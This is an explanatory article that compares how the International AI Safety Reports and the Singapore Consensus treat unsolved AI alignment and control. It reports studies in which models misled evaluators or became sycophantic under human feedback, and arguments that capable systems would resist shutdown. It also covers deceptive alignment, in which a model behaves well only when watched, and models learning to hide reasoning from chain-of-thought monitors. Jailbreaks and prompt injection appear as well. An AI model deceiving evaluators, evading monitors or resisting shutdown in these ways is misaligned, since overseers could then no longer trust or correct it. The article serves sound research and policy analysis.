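# What the International AI Safety Reports and the Singapore Consensus say about unsolved AI alignment

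## The reports and the terms they use

The International AI Safety Reports and the Singapore Consensus are two series of documents in which international groups of experts assess the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The Reports stem from a 2023 summit of governments and summarise scientific evidence. The Singapore Consensus comes from two conferences in Singapore, in 2025 and 2026, and lists technical problems that deserve more research. Both concern general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks), such as the language models behind chatbots. People who write about AI risk often cite them for the claim that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably do what people intend, or how to keep it under control.

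Whether the documents support that claim depends a good deal on how they use their terms. They do not all use "alignment" or "control" in the same sense, and they do not always discuss the same AI systems.

### Five documents, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023 the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The resulting Bletchley Declaration said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, among the most capable models, and named misuse, cybersecurity and issues of control. The governments present also agreed to support an international scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, went on to chair.

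Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), or the Interim Report, came out in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. They had about six months, and Bengio conceded in a closing note that, because of the short schedule, the report left out many important issues or treated them only briefly.

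The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), hereafter "the 2025 Report", appeared in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The number of contributors had grown to 96, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined the nominating bodies. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. "Current" systems in the 2025 Report are therefore those of late 2024.

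On 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met at the Singapore Conference on AI. They discussed a draft from an eight-member planning committee that included Bengio, and the draft then went through several rounds of revision. The resulting 2025 Consensus, set out in *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), sorts technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they exist.

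The second full Report followed in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote this 2026 Report with guidance from over 100 experts. They limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement broader assessments, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. The 2026 Report still covers loss of control but drops the earlier treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm.

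The 2026 Consensus is the most recent of the five. Over 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the text in July. They added a fourth research area, societal resilience, arguing that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough. A companion report covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight.

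### Summaries of evidence and lists of priorities

The International AI Safety Reports and the Singapore Consensus are different kinds of document, so quotations from them do not carry equal weight.

The Reports cover what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist to reduce them. They cite studies, say where the evidence is thin, and record disagreement among experts. They recommend no specific policies, though the early editions contain some calls to action. In the conclusion of the Interim Report, Bengio and his co-authors invoked the precautionary principle to argue for an urgent effort to build consensus and fund work on the risks. The 2025 Report ends with a similar call but doesn't invoke the principle. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described their text as "not prescriptive about what should be done".

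The Singapore documents are research agendas. Their organisers wrote on the conference website, in SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), that they aimed to demonstrate "substantial consensus" around important areas of technical safety research. Song and colleagues left out research on AI policy and wrote that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. They compiled their list from the 2025 Report and existing agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Because the Consensus builds on the Reports, it is not an independent check on them.

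Listing a topic as a research priority means judging that more work on it would be valuable. People can share that judgement while disagreeing about how dangerous the underlying problem is. For example, someone who thinks it implausible that humanity will lose control of AI could still want better ways of measuring the risk.

Not every priority marks a scientific gap. In a note that sorts the 2026 priorities by policy area, Bengio and colleagues include child safety and image-based abuse but observe that the science there is comparatively mature. In their view, these areas mostly lack standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A problem's presence on the list does not by itself show that it is unsolved, so readers also have to check how the problem is described.

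The 2026 Consensus also addresses policy, although it describes itself as "not a policy document". It urges companies and governments to share safety information and argues that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

### Alignment, misalignment, control and loss of control

All five documents contain a glossary, and the entries are surprisingly different given how many members the groups share. The two editions of the Consensus define the terms below identically.

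| Term | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report | 2025 Consensus and 2026 Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The process of bringing a system's goals and behaviours into line with its developer's values and intentions | An AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values | As in 2025, with "norms" added | Creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values; the current emphasis "tends to be on behaviour" |
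| Misalignment | No entry | A propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values | As in 2025, with "norms" added | No entry |
| Control | No entry | The ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it if it acts in unwanted ways | The ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it | Monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, so that it behaves as desired |
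| Loss of control scenario | No entry | AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and there is no clear way to regain it | As in 2025 | No entry |
| Artificial general intelligence | A possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks | As in the Interim Report | As in the Interim Report | AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans |
| Artificial superintelligence | No entry | No entry | No entry | AI that can accomplish any cognitive work far beyond human level |

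The Interim Report and the Consensus use "alignment" for something developers do, while the 2025 and 2026 Reports use it for a property that a system has to a greater or lesser degree. "Alignment is unsolved" can therefore mean that developers lack a dependable procedure for making systems behave as intended, or that the systems they have built do not behave that way. Developers could lack such a procedure even if a particular system happens to behave as intended.

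The definitions also differ on whose intentions count. The 2024 Interim Report counts only the developer's. The later Reports say that, depending on context, the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A chatbot that does what its developer intends at its users' expense would be aligned under the 2024 definition but might not be under the later ones. In discussing loss of control, the 2025 Report uses a stricter definition than the one in its glossary, and calls a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of both its developers and its users.

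A deeper difference concerns goals and behaviour. The Interim Report covers both. Song and colleagues also cover both, but they add in parentheses that the emphasis at present tends to be on behaviour. This does not mean that researchers study only behaviour.

Both full Reports describe an experiment that shows why the difference matters. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had behaved exactly as the researchers wanted during training, but it had learned to reach a location. Watching it play the original levels would not have revealed this.

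In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues use both senses within a single section. They first explain misaligned systems as ones with goals that conflict with people's intentions. A few pages later they describe misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with those intentions, and then return to goals in a text box. Their example from an existing system is behavioural: an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack him. They call the chatbot misaligned because nobody intended such outputs, which doesn't require showing that it wanted anything.

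Bengio and the 2025 writing group acknowledge that researchers do not understand well what a "goal" is in a general-purpose model and cannot observe one directly. Evidence of misaligned behaviour is therefore much easier to find than evidence of misaligned goals, and citing the first as if it were the second overstates what the evidence shows.

Both full Reports also use "control" to mean people's ability to oversee a system and to change or stop what it does, while the Consensus uses it to mean the work of monitoring a finished system and stepping in when necessary. An operator who watches an AI agent around the clock but cannot stop it is doing control in the Consensus's sense but does not have control in the Reports' sense. When the Consensus says that control needs more research, it is therefore referring to techniques for monitoring and intervening, and not directly to whether people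 can still switch the systems off.

The boundary between controlling a system and designing it also depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. Song and colleagues give the example of an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter belongs to design if one counts it as part of the system, and to control otherwise.

Loss of control is a much stronger notion than a lapse in either sense. The 2025 Report and the 2026 Report reserve the term for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The 2026 Report adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it explicitly distinguishes such scenarios from the unwanted behaviour of present systems. The threatening chatbot was misaligned, but nobody lost control of it in this sense.

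People could also lose control of AI without misalignment, so solving alignment would not prevent every loss of control. A person could deliberately instruct a capable system to resist interference and ignore later orders, and it would then escape control while doing what its user asked. Or people might stop supervising AI decisions because they trust them, or because the decisions come too fast to follow. The Reports call this "passive" loss of control. They concentrate on the "active" kind, in which a system's own behaviour undermines human oversight, and most discussions of it focus on misalignment as the cause.

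### General-purpose, frontier and superhuman AI

"General-purpose" describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. The term includes a mediocre chatbot but excludes a chess program that beats every human player, since the program does only one thing. The glossaries call such systems narrow AI. Findings about general-purpose AI therefore cover systems ranging from models that people use every day to ones that do not exist.

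The word "frontier" refers to a narrower range of models, but which models it covers changes as new ones are released. Bengio recorded in the Interim Report that the Bletchley summit used it to mean models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. OpenAI's o1 was a leading example when the 2025 Report went to press. Eighteen months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and its much greater ability to carry out cyberattacks.

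Only artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by fixed levels of capability. All five documents define AGI. The Singapore Consensus sets the lower threshold, "most" cognitive work, while the Reports require "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. The Consensus adds that AGI would be highly autonomous and could do most economically valuable remote work. It is also the only document that defines superintelligence. It states that its definitions only record how it uses the terms and that it does not claim they are better than others.

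The International AI Safety Reports mostly do not use these levels. The 2025 report covers the most advanced general-purpose AI of the time and future systems "that might be even more capable". That phrase compares future systems with present ones, so an AI could fit it while remaining well below human level at many tasks. The Reports set no human benchmark even when they discuss losing control. The 2025 report lists abilities that might let a system undermine oversight, including deception, offensive hacking and copying itself, and says that experts do not know which combination would be enough. The answer would depend in part on the safeguards around the system.

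The phrase "unsolved alignment" can therefore refer to claims of different strengths. The weakest is that today's models sometimes act against their developers' wishes. A stronger claim is that no known method will keep the next generation of agents from doing so. The strongest is that nobody could align a system far beyond human ability, and evidence for the weaker claims does not establish it. Interpreting a passage cited from these documents requires identifying exactly what it describes as unsolved, and for which systems.

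## What the January 2025 report says about aligning AI

The 2025 Report has no chapter on alignment. It discusses the subject in section 2.2.3, on loss of control; section 3.2.1, on technical obstacles to managing risk; and section 3.4.1, on training more trustworthy models. Two summaries at the front, a short list of key findings and a longer executive summary, condense this material for policymakers. These passages use different wording and sometimes discuss different problems.

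### What current methods cannot do

The strongest statement is in section 3.4.1: despite progress in training models to function more safely, "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions". The executive summary uses "outputs" instead of "actions", which fits the evidence better. "Actions" suggests an AI agent doing damage in the world, but most of the failures cited are text that a chatbot should have refused to write.

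Users also provoke many of these failures deliberately. Developers use adversarial training, collecting inputs that make a model misbehave and training the model to handle them. But people keep finding new inputs that work, known as jailbreaks. They have obtained bomb-making instructions by asking in Morse code or Swahili, or by hiding the request in an unfinished computer program. Users got around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 within days of its release. Researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by training it further on just ten examples of harmful text.

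Results like these show that developers could not make their models refuse reliably, but they are weak evidence about whether models have goals of their own. A jailbroken chatbot is doing what its user asked, so it is not necessarily misaligned under the stricter definition in section 2.2.3, which requires acting against both developers and users. Anyone who cites the "no current method" sentence to show that AI will turn against people is relying largely on evidence about misuse.

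The International AI Safety Report also supports this claim with failures that need no attacker. Chatbots have leaked private information, produced hateful text, invented facts and pandered to their users' opinions. Developers knew about these problems but had not managed to eliminate them.

"Reliably" is also a high standard. In one experiment the report cites, a system blocked more than 95% of attacks of a given kind after seeing a single example of that kind. That is a good result, but an attacker who can keep trying, or switch to a different kind of attack, may still get through.

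The International AI Safety Report also says in section 3.4.1 that researchers do not know how to specify abstract human preferences and values in a form they can use to train general-purpose AI. Examples include reporting the truth, working out what a user wants and doing it, and avoiding harmful actions. Developers therefore train on substitutes for these values, such as whether people rate an answer highly. The report adds that it is unclear whether anyone could specify them in this form at all.

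The key findings are less blunt than section 3.4.1. In them, Bengio and his co-authors call risk management techniques "nascent" and add that progress is possible. They also list questions on which researchers broadly agree that advances would be helpful, including how to design general-purpose AI to behave reliably.

### Guarantees and safe-by-design proposals

The 2025 Report says that computer scientists cannot promise that "System X will not do Y" (section 3.2.1). It also says that no practical technique yields even approximate guarantees, and that nobody has a viable way to rigorously quantify the risk of unforeseen failures in large systems (section 3.4.1). The executive summary says that other safety-critical fields do have such estimates or guarantees. The Interim Report of May 2024 had already made the same point about quantitative guarantees, and had warned that the available technical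 methods "all have limitations".

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report attributes developers' limited understanding of language models to how the models are made. An engineer who writes a web search engine can say what each component does and trace an odd result back to its cause. A language model is instead produced by an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, millions of times over, until the model's output matches the training data. Developers can observe what the model does but can explain very little of how it does it. The report expresses doubt that studying the internals will be enough to fix this, because models spread information across many components, and it suggests that modern systems may be too complex for guarantees about their performance.

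A model can behave well nearly all of the time even if nobody can guarantee that it will. The claim that such guarantees are missing is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that models are unsafe, and the two should not be confused. The lack of a guarantee matters most where a single failure would cause serious harm, or where a system will face untested situations.

Some researchers hope to obtain guarantees by building AI differently. These "safe-by-design" proposals often combine three parts:

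- a specification of which outcomes are acceptable and which are not, possibly in ordinary language;
- a "world model", which captures approximate relations of cause and effect and predicts what would follow from each action the AI might take;
- a verifier, which checks those predictions against the specification and rejects any action that would lead to a forbidden outcome.

A mathematical bound is attractive because it could hold even in situations outside the AI's training and testing, where spot checks are of little use. The researchers also see a way to build systems that advance science without acting autonomously, which should make them easier to control. But a bound is only as good as the world model and the specification it is based on. If the model leaves out a side effect, the verifier cannot detect it.

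The report describes these proposals as theoretical. No one had demonstrated a practically useful, provable guarantee for general-purpose AI, and its writers expected that success would need significant technical advances and perhaps a different architecture. Bengio co-authored both papers that the passage cites: a 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" and a paper on whether a cautious statistical predictor could stop an agent from doing harm. His stake in this research may help explain why the advantages get so much space, but it also lends credibility to the admission that the approach had not yet produced such a guarantee.

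### Goal misspecification and the human-feedback study

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report uses two mechanisms to explain why training goes wrong. The first is goal misspecification, a mismatch between the objective developers give an AI and what they intend. Because of this mismatch, training rewards the wrong behavior and the AI learns it.

The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. People first compare or rate the model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly. Developers want good answers, but the score only measures predicted human approval. If people tend to approve of answers that flatter them or sound confident, the language model can raise its score by giving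 such answers.

The report relies most heavily on an experiment that tested whether this happens with mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge the answers of two small language models, each with about seven billion parameters, before and after feedback training. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs.

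For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Evaluators in their pilot study had checked programs similarly, by writing a couple of simple tests.

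The researchers then recruited 35 people for the reading task and ten students for the programming task, and sampled 250 questions for each. The readers had three minutes per answer and access to the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The researchers paid both groups more for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

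| Measure | Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often people approved an output | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| How often people judged wrongly, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| How often people accepted a wrong output, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

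The models' accuracy barely improved. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether answers were correct. Accuracy then rose, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The feedback-trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model wrote convoluted code that was hard to inspect. In one case, its program passed all of an evaluator's own tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. Before feedback training, the model's attempt was more readable and passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it often failed the evaluator's first test.

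The International AI Safety Report describes this experiment inaccurately in section 2.2.3. It describes an AI that learned from people working under time pressure and wrote increasingly false text summaries. The experiment didn't involve summaries. Its time limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to the feedback used to train them, and accuracy stayed roughly level. Section 3.4.1 is closer to what happened. It describes systems that learned to obscure their mistakes on hard questions instead of becoming more accurate.

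Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the study's code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of its findings. They think the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

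This undercuts one statement in the 2025 Report, that current training may lead models to mislead people by making errors harder to spot. The statement appears in the executive summary and again in section 3.4.1, and it drew heavily on this experiment. The percentages in the table can no longer be cited as established.

The general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead has other support. Chandna and colleagues explicitly do not dispute it, and Carroll had already co-written another study that Bengio's group cites, in which language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned manipulative strategies to win approval.

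The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives further evidence from a widely used product. After an April 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic and endorsed one user's claim to be God. The 2025 Report had already described milder sycophancy in several widely used chatbots. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which human preference data tilts the reward and pushes a model towards uncritical agreement.

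Invented references are a similar case. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that this laborious step is skipped when feedback is collected. The paper still treats the experiment by Wen and colleagues as its closest predecessor, so the disputed result continues to be cited.

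### Goal misgeneralisation and the coin experiment

Better feedback would not solve everything, because an AI can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and the coin-collecting agent from the previous section is the standard example. Langosco and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2022, wanted the agent to pick up the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But going to the coin's usual place earned the same reward in every training level, so the feedback did not distinguish between the two goals.

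The mechanisms need different remedies. Where the reward is wrong, developers need better judgements of what the AI did. The coin agent's rewards were accurate, so checking them more carefully would not have helped. It needed more varied training, with coins in other places. This is much harder for a general-purpose system, because developers cannot list all the situations it will meet, let alone train it on them.

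The coin agent was a narrow system that played a video game. The International AI Safety Report says in section 2.2.3 that there is little evidence that misgeneralisation is currently a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI, but that it may explain why users can talk chatbots into harmful behaviour. For example, a chatbot that learned to refuse dangerous requests in English may comply when the same request comes in a language that was rare in its safety training.

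The language example is some evidence that a system learned the wrong goal, but it is weaker than the coin example. In the game, researchers could see the agent run competently to the wrong place, so they had good grounds for saying that it had learned a different goal. A chatbot that answers a dangerous question in Swahili may not have a different goal, because its training may just not have carried over to that language. Misspecification was therefore the better supported of the two mechanisms in the systems people were using.

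### Progress with feedback and debate

The January 2025 report also says that human feedback, despite its flaws, had substantially reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as the tendency of language models to produce unwanted offensive text. So the same method can suppress behaviour that people easily recognise as bad, such as offensive text, and encourage behaviour that they mistake for good, such as making a long argument that contains a subtle error.

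More detailed feedback can help, but it takes more time and effort to collect. AI systems can also generate some of the feedback, which greatly increases the quantity. Even so, the amount of explicit human oversight in this stage of training is tiny compared with the trillions of pieces of data a model first learns from, and the International AI Safety Report says this stage is unlikely to fully remove harmful knowledge acquired earlier. The report also says that "machine unlearning", which aims to delete dangerous capabilities from a finished model, often only suppresses them.

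The January 2025 report treats scalable oversight as a somewhat promising approach to tasks that people cannot easily check. Researchers test such methods by seeing whether a person can get an AI to correctly do a task that the person could neither demonstrate nor judge the result of unaided. In one method, debate, the AI argues with itself over the right answer, and a human judge decides based on the exchange. The idea is that a false claim should be easier to catch when an equally capable opponent is trying to expose it.

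By December 2024, several experiments had found that debate could help judges reach the right answer on hard questions. Whether debate also improves training matters for alignment, because a method could help judges without giving the AI a better incentive to be honest. On this question, the International AI Safety Report could cite only preliminary results from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), who trained language models to win debates and found that judges became more accurate.

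All the positive results came from simple reading comprehension. Kenton and colleagues (2024) got mixed results on other tasks, such as mathematics problems. Reading comprehension is probably a favourable case, because the debaters can quote the text that contains the answer. Much of the work that people will want scalable oversight for, such as checking a large piece of software or a new scientific argument, has no such text. No one had used these methods to train a general-purpose system either. The experiments support further research on debate, but as of December 2024 they did not show that it could supervise highly capable AI.

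### Why a capable system might avoid oversight

Both mechanisms explain how an AI might end up with the wrong goals, but not why those goals would lead it to resist control. Some researchers use mathematics to explain this. Put informally, they argue that almost any goal is harder to achieve reliably if someone else can interfere. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

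As a toy version of the mathematics, suppose a machine could end up in any one of ten situations, and in exactly one of them its overseers have switched it off. If each situation is given a random value, so that every ranking is equally likely, being switched off ranks highest one time in ten. In the other nine cases, the machine can do better by staying on, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. With a hundred situations, it has that reason in 99 cases out of 100. It doesn't need a special desire to survive, because staying on leaves more possibilities open.

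The formal results are more general than this, but the reasoning is related. Turner and colleagues made the argument for optimal policies in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), and Krakovna and Kramár (2023) applied it to trained agents. In Bengio and colleagues' summary, most of the ways a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead it to seek power or undermine control. If training produces unintended goals, those goals will disproportionately give the system a reason to evade its overseers.

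The International AI Safety Report then explains why this does not show that such behaviour is likely in practice. First, some of the key models assume that every way of generalising from the training data is equally likely, which the report says is wrong. In the toy example, the figure of nine in ten comes from assuming that every ranking is equally likely. Real training favours some outcomes over others, and developers choose the training to favour the ones they want. If training strongly favours systems that accept being switched off, it does not matter that such systems are a small minority of the possible ones.

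This objection removes a reason to expect trouble, but it gives no reason to think AI systems will be safe. Training might favour compliant systems, or ones that comply only when someone is watching. To know which, researchers would need to understand how models generalise, and the International AI Safety Report says this understanding still needs to improve.

The report's other, more fundamental objection is that the mathematics is about systems with goals, but researchers can neither define goals well nor observe them in general-purpose models. A theorem about ideal goal-seekers applies to a language model only to the extent that the model resembles one. The report concludes that experiments may eventually support or undermine the mathematical models, and notes that relevant studies of language models had only begun to appear. At the end of 2024, the power-seeking results were a reason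 to look for control-undermining behaviour, but not a basis for estimating how likely it was.

### Whether alignment gets harder as AI improves

The International AI Safety Report draws firm conclusions about present methods, but it calls the evidence "mixed" on whether alignment will become easier or harder as AI grows more capable. It gives this assessment separately for each of the two mechanisms.

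The worry about misspecification is that people will find it harder to give reliable feedback as tasks become more complex. In at least some settings, more capable systems also seem better at finding behaviour that the feedback rewards by mistake. But the report also notes that human feedback has reduced offensive outputs, and it cites some evidence that AI can already help people give feedback faster or more accurately. Which effect is stronger depends on whether AI improves faster at helping supervisors or at fooling them, and the studies available in 2024 could not settle that.

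Misgeneralisation errors typically decline when developers supply more feedback or a wider range of examples, which is a reason for optimism. A reason for concern is situational awareness, a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is observing it. The International AI Safety Report illustrates the problem with a dog that is told off for jumping on the sofa. The dog may learn to stay off the sofa, or to stay off only while its owner is at home. A system without situational awareness cannot learn the second lesson, but a more capable one could.

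Such a system would be "deceptively aligned", meaning that it would look well behaved at first and its misalignment would be hard to detect. More feedback of the usual kind might not help, since the system would behave well whenever it was assessed. Some experiments had found that standard safety techniques do not easily detect or remove such problems. But researchers had mostly studied these problems in artificial settings, and Bengio and his co-authors say that the evidence gives little indication of how likely they are to arise in practice.

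The "no current method" sentence describes the techniques of late 2024, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast. The report lists the question of when alignment becomes easier or harder among the main gaps in the evidence. It also does not conclude from the weakness of current methods that people will lose control of AI, and the experts disagreed widely about that prospect.

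## What the February 2026 report says about aligning AI

The plainest statement about alignment in either full Report is in section 2.2.2 of the second, on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues write there that, while AI alignment "in general remains an open scientific problem", researchers are starting to develop "potentially promising directions" for addressing the root causes of misalignment.

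The sentence opens a subsection called "Mitigations" and introduces a list of research projects. Bengio and his co-authors do not argue for it or repeat it in the executive summary or in the boxes of key information that open section 2.2.2 and section 3.3, on technical safeguards. The closest passage in the executive summary is about reliability. According to that passage, current techniques reduce the rate of failures (fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice), but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. A reader could accept this without having a view on whether AI systems have the wrong goals.

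"In general" is also ambiguous. It could mean alignment as a whole, or alignment for every system and task, as opposed to particular cases where developers have succeeded. Neither reading implies that present systems misbehave most of the time, since a problem stays open until someone solves it completely.

### The works cited for the "open problem" clause

The report cites three works after the clause. The oldest is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in *Science* in 1960. Wiener warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argues that modern training methods could produce systems with unintended goals. The third work is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive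 Survey* by Ji and colleagues (2023).

Wiener's essay shows that the worry is old, and Ngo and his co-authors explain why it applies to today's kind of AI. Only the survey reviews the field's attempted solutions, and it dates from 2023, before the reasoning models and most of the agents that the 2026 Report discusses. None of the three could establish that alignment was still unsolved at the end of 2025. A few pages earlier, Bengio and colleagues cite the same three works, plus one other, to define goal misspecification, so they look like standard references for the subject rather than evidence chosen for this claim. Two of the three also have co-authors who worked on the Report. Sören Mindermann advised Bengio, and Kwan Yee Ng was in the writing group.

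This is a smaller weakness than it may seem. No experiment can show that a solution does not exist anywhere, and scientists in other fields also cite reviews when they call a problem open. The better evidence is in section 3.3, where the report describes how each available method falls short.

### Research directions, AI control and safeguards

Shortly before the "open problem" clause, Bengio and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether existing research directions will suffice as AI systems become more capable. This is a separate claim, because a problem can be open even when everyone expects current approaches to solve it eventually. Bengio and colleagues make no prediction either way, so quoting the passage as a finding that existing approaches will fail misrepresents it.

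The Report also calls the field of "AI control" nascent. This term is narrower than "control" in the Report's glossary. Researchers in this field assume that a system may be misaligned and look for ways to stop it from doing harm anyway. For example, they might monitor its reasoning or write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is unlikely to get around the measures that contain it. The two papers cited after the word "nascent" come from Anthropic and test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They document a weakness in one of the field's tools, which is only indirect evidence about how mature the field is.

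In the strongest sentence of the January 2025 report, Bengio and his co-authors wrote that no current method could "reliably" prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. Section 3.3 of the February 2026 report contains a closely similar sentence, which says that developers still cannot "fully" prevent well-known and overtly harmful actions, such as giving users instructions for crimes. The newer sentence claims less, because a safeguard that blocked 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests might count as reliable for many purposes but would not fully prevent harm.

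In a prompt injection attack, someone gives an AI system malicious instructions, often hidden in a web page or database that the system reads. In developers' own tests, these attacks succeed less often against newer models, but attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, that chance would be roughly 7%, and an attacker with fifty attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a defence that stops more than nine attacks in ten can still fail against a persistent attacker.

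Much of section 3.3 concerns misuse of this kind, but its discussion of what developers should train a model to do bears more directly on alignment. One example is the question of whether a doctor should prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. The drug would lower her risk of a stroke but could cause internal bleeding. Even an experienced doctor needs time to assess a chatbot's answer, so a hurried rater can't give dependable feedback on it.

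Even with perfect raters, some difficulties would remain, because people disagree about what a good answer is. The Report's example is a family divided over euthanasia for a comatose uncle. Developers can make a model decline such questions, follow the median view in some sample of people, or adapt to each user, but no option aligns it equally with everyone. Some researchers argue that technical attempts to balance preferences distract from deeper questions about power and wealth. Experiments cannot settle whose values a system should follow, so this part of alignment is not purely a scientific problem.

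### The remedies and their results so far

In section 2.2.2, Bengio and colleagues name the remedies that researchers are pursuing. The results they give for them are mostly in section 3.3.

| Remedy | How it is meant to help | Results in the 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Varied training environments | A system that trains in many different situations is less likely to learn a goal that fits only some of them | Listed as promising; even a perfect training signal can produce a model that fails in unfamiliar situations |
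| Interpretability | Researchers examine a model's internal computations for signs of trouble | Helped evaluators find harmful behaviours in a proof of concept; little use in commercial systems |
| Scalable oversight | AI systems help people supervise other AI systems | Limited reliability; the public does not know how much developers use it to train leading models |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | A monitor reads the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before answering | Effective at spotting flawed reasoning, but can be unreliable |
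| Non-agentic systems | An AI that predicts but does not pursue goals could help oversee agents that do | A research direction, with no results given |

The report cites work from 2022 on varied training, including the experiment with the coin-collecting agent. It also cites *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which proposes concentrating training on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result. Those should include the rare cases in which the goal the agent has learned and the goal its developers intended lead to different actions. This is a sensible response to the coin problem, but it requires a measure of how far short the agent fell. The score provides that measure in a video game, while nothing comparable exists for a question like the one about warfarin.

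Interpretability has moved a little closer to practical use. In 2025 Anthropic began analysing the internals of its models to study situational awareness and what it called "intent". According to Bengio and colleagues, such methods are not yet common, and nobody has shown that they can compete with other ways of evaluating a model. Other researchers try to prove mathematically that a model meets certain safety conditions. These proofs assume the model will face the same conditions in use as in testing, and the techniques do not work on large models. Experts disagree considerably about how promising the two approaches are.

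Developers can use a monitor to flag suspicious reasoning in a model's chain of thought. If they also penalise the model in training whenever the monitor flags something, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving without writing down the suspicious reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI found that this kind of training can teach a model to do the latter. A monitor is therefore most useful for detecting misbehaviour if developers don't train on its output, though they will be most tempted to do so when it flags problems often.

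The proposal for non-agentic AI comes from a 2025 paper whose first author is Bengio, who also co-wrote the work on safe-by-design AI cited in the 2025 Report. Like that work, the proposal had not yet produced a working system that could test its main promise. Training with human feedback, the method developers rely on, is not listed among the promising directions. The 2026 Report calls it an effective way to teach beneficial behaviour in section 3.3, but warns that pushing too hard for human approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic.

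### From "mixed" evidence to "early evidence"

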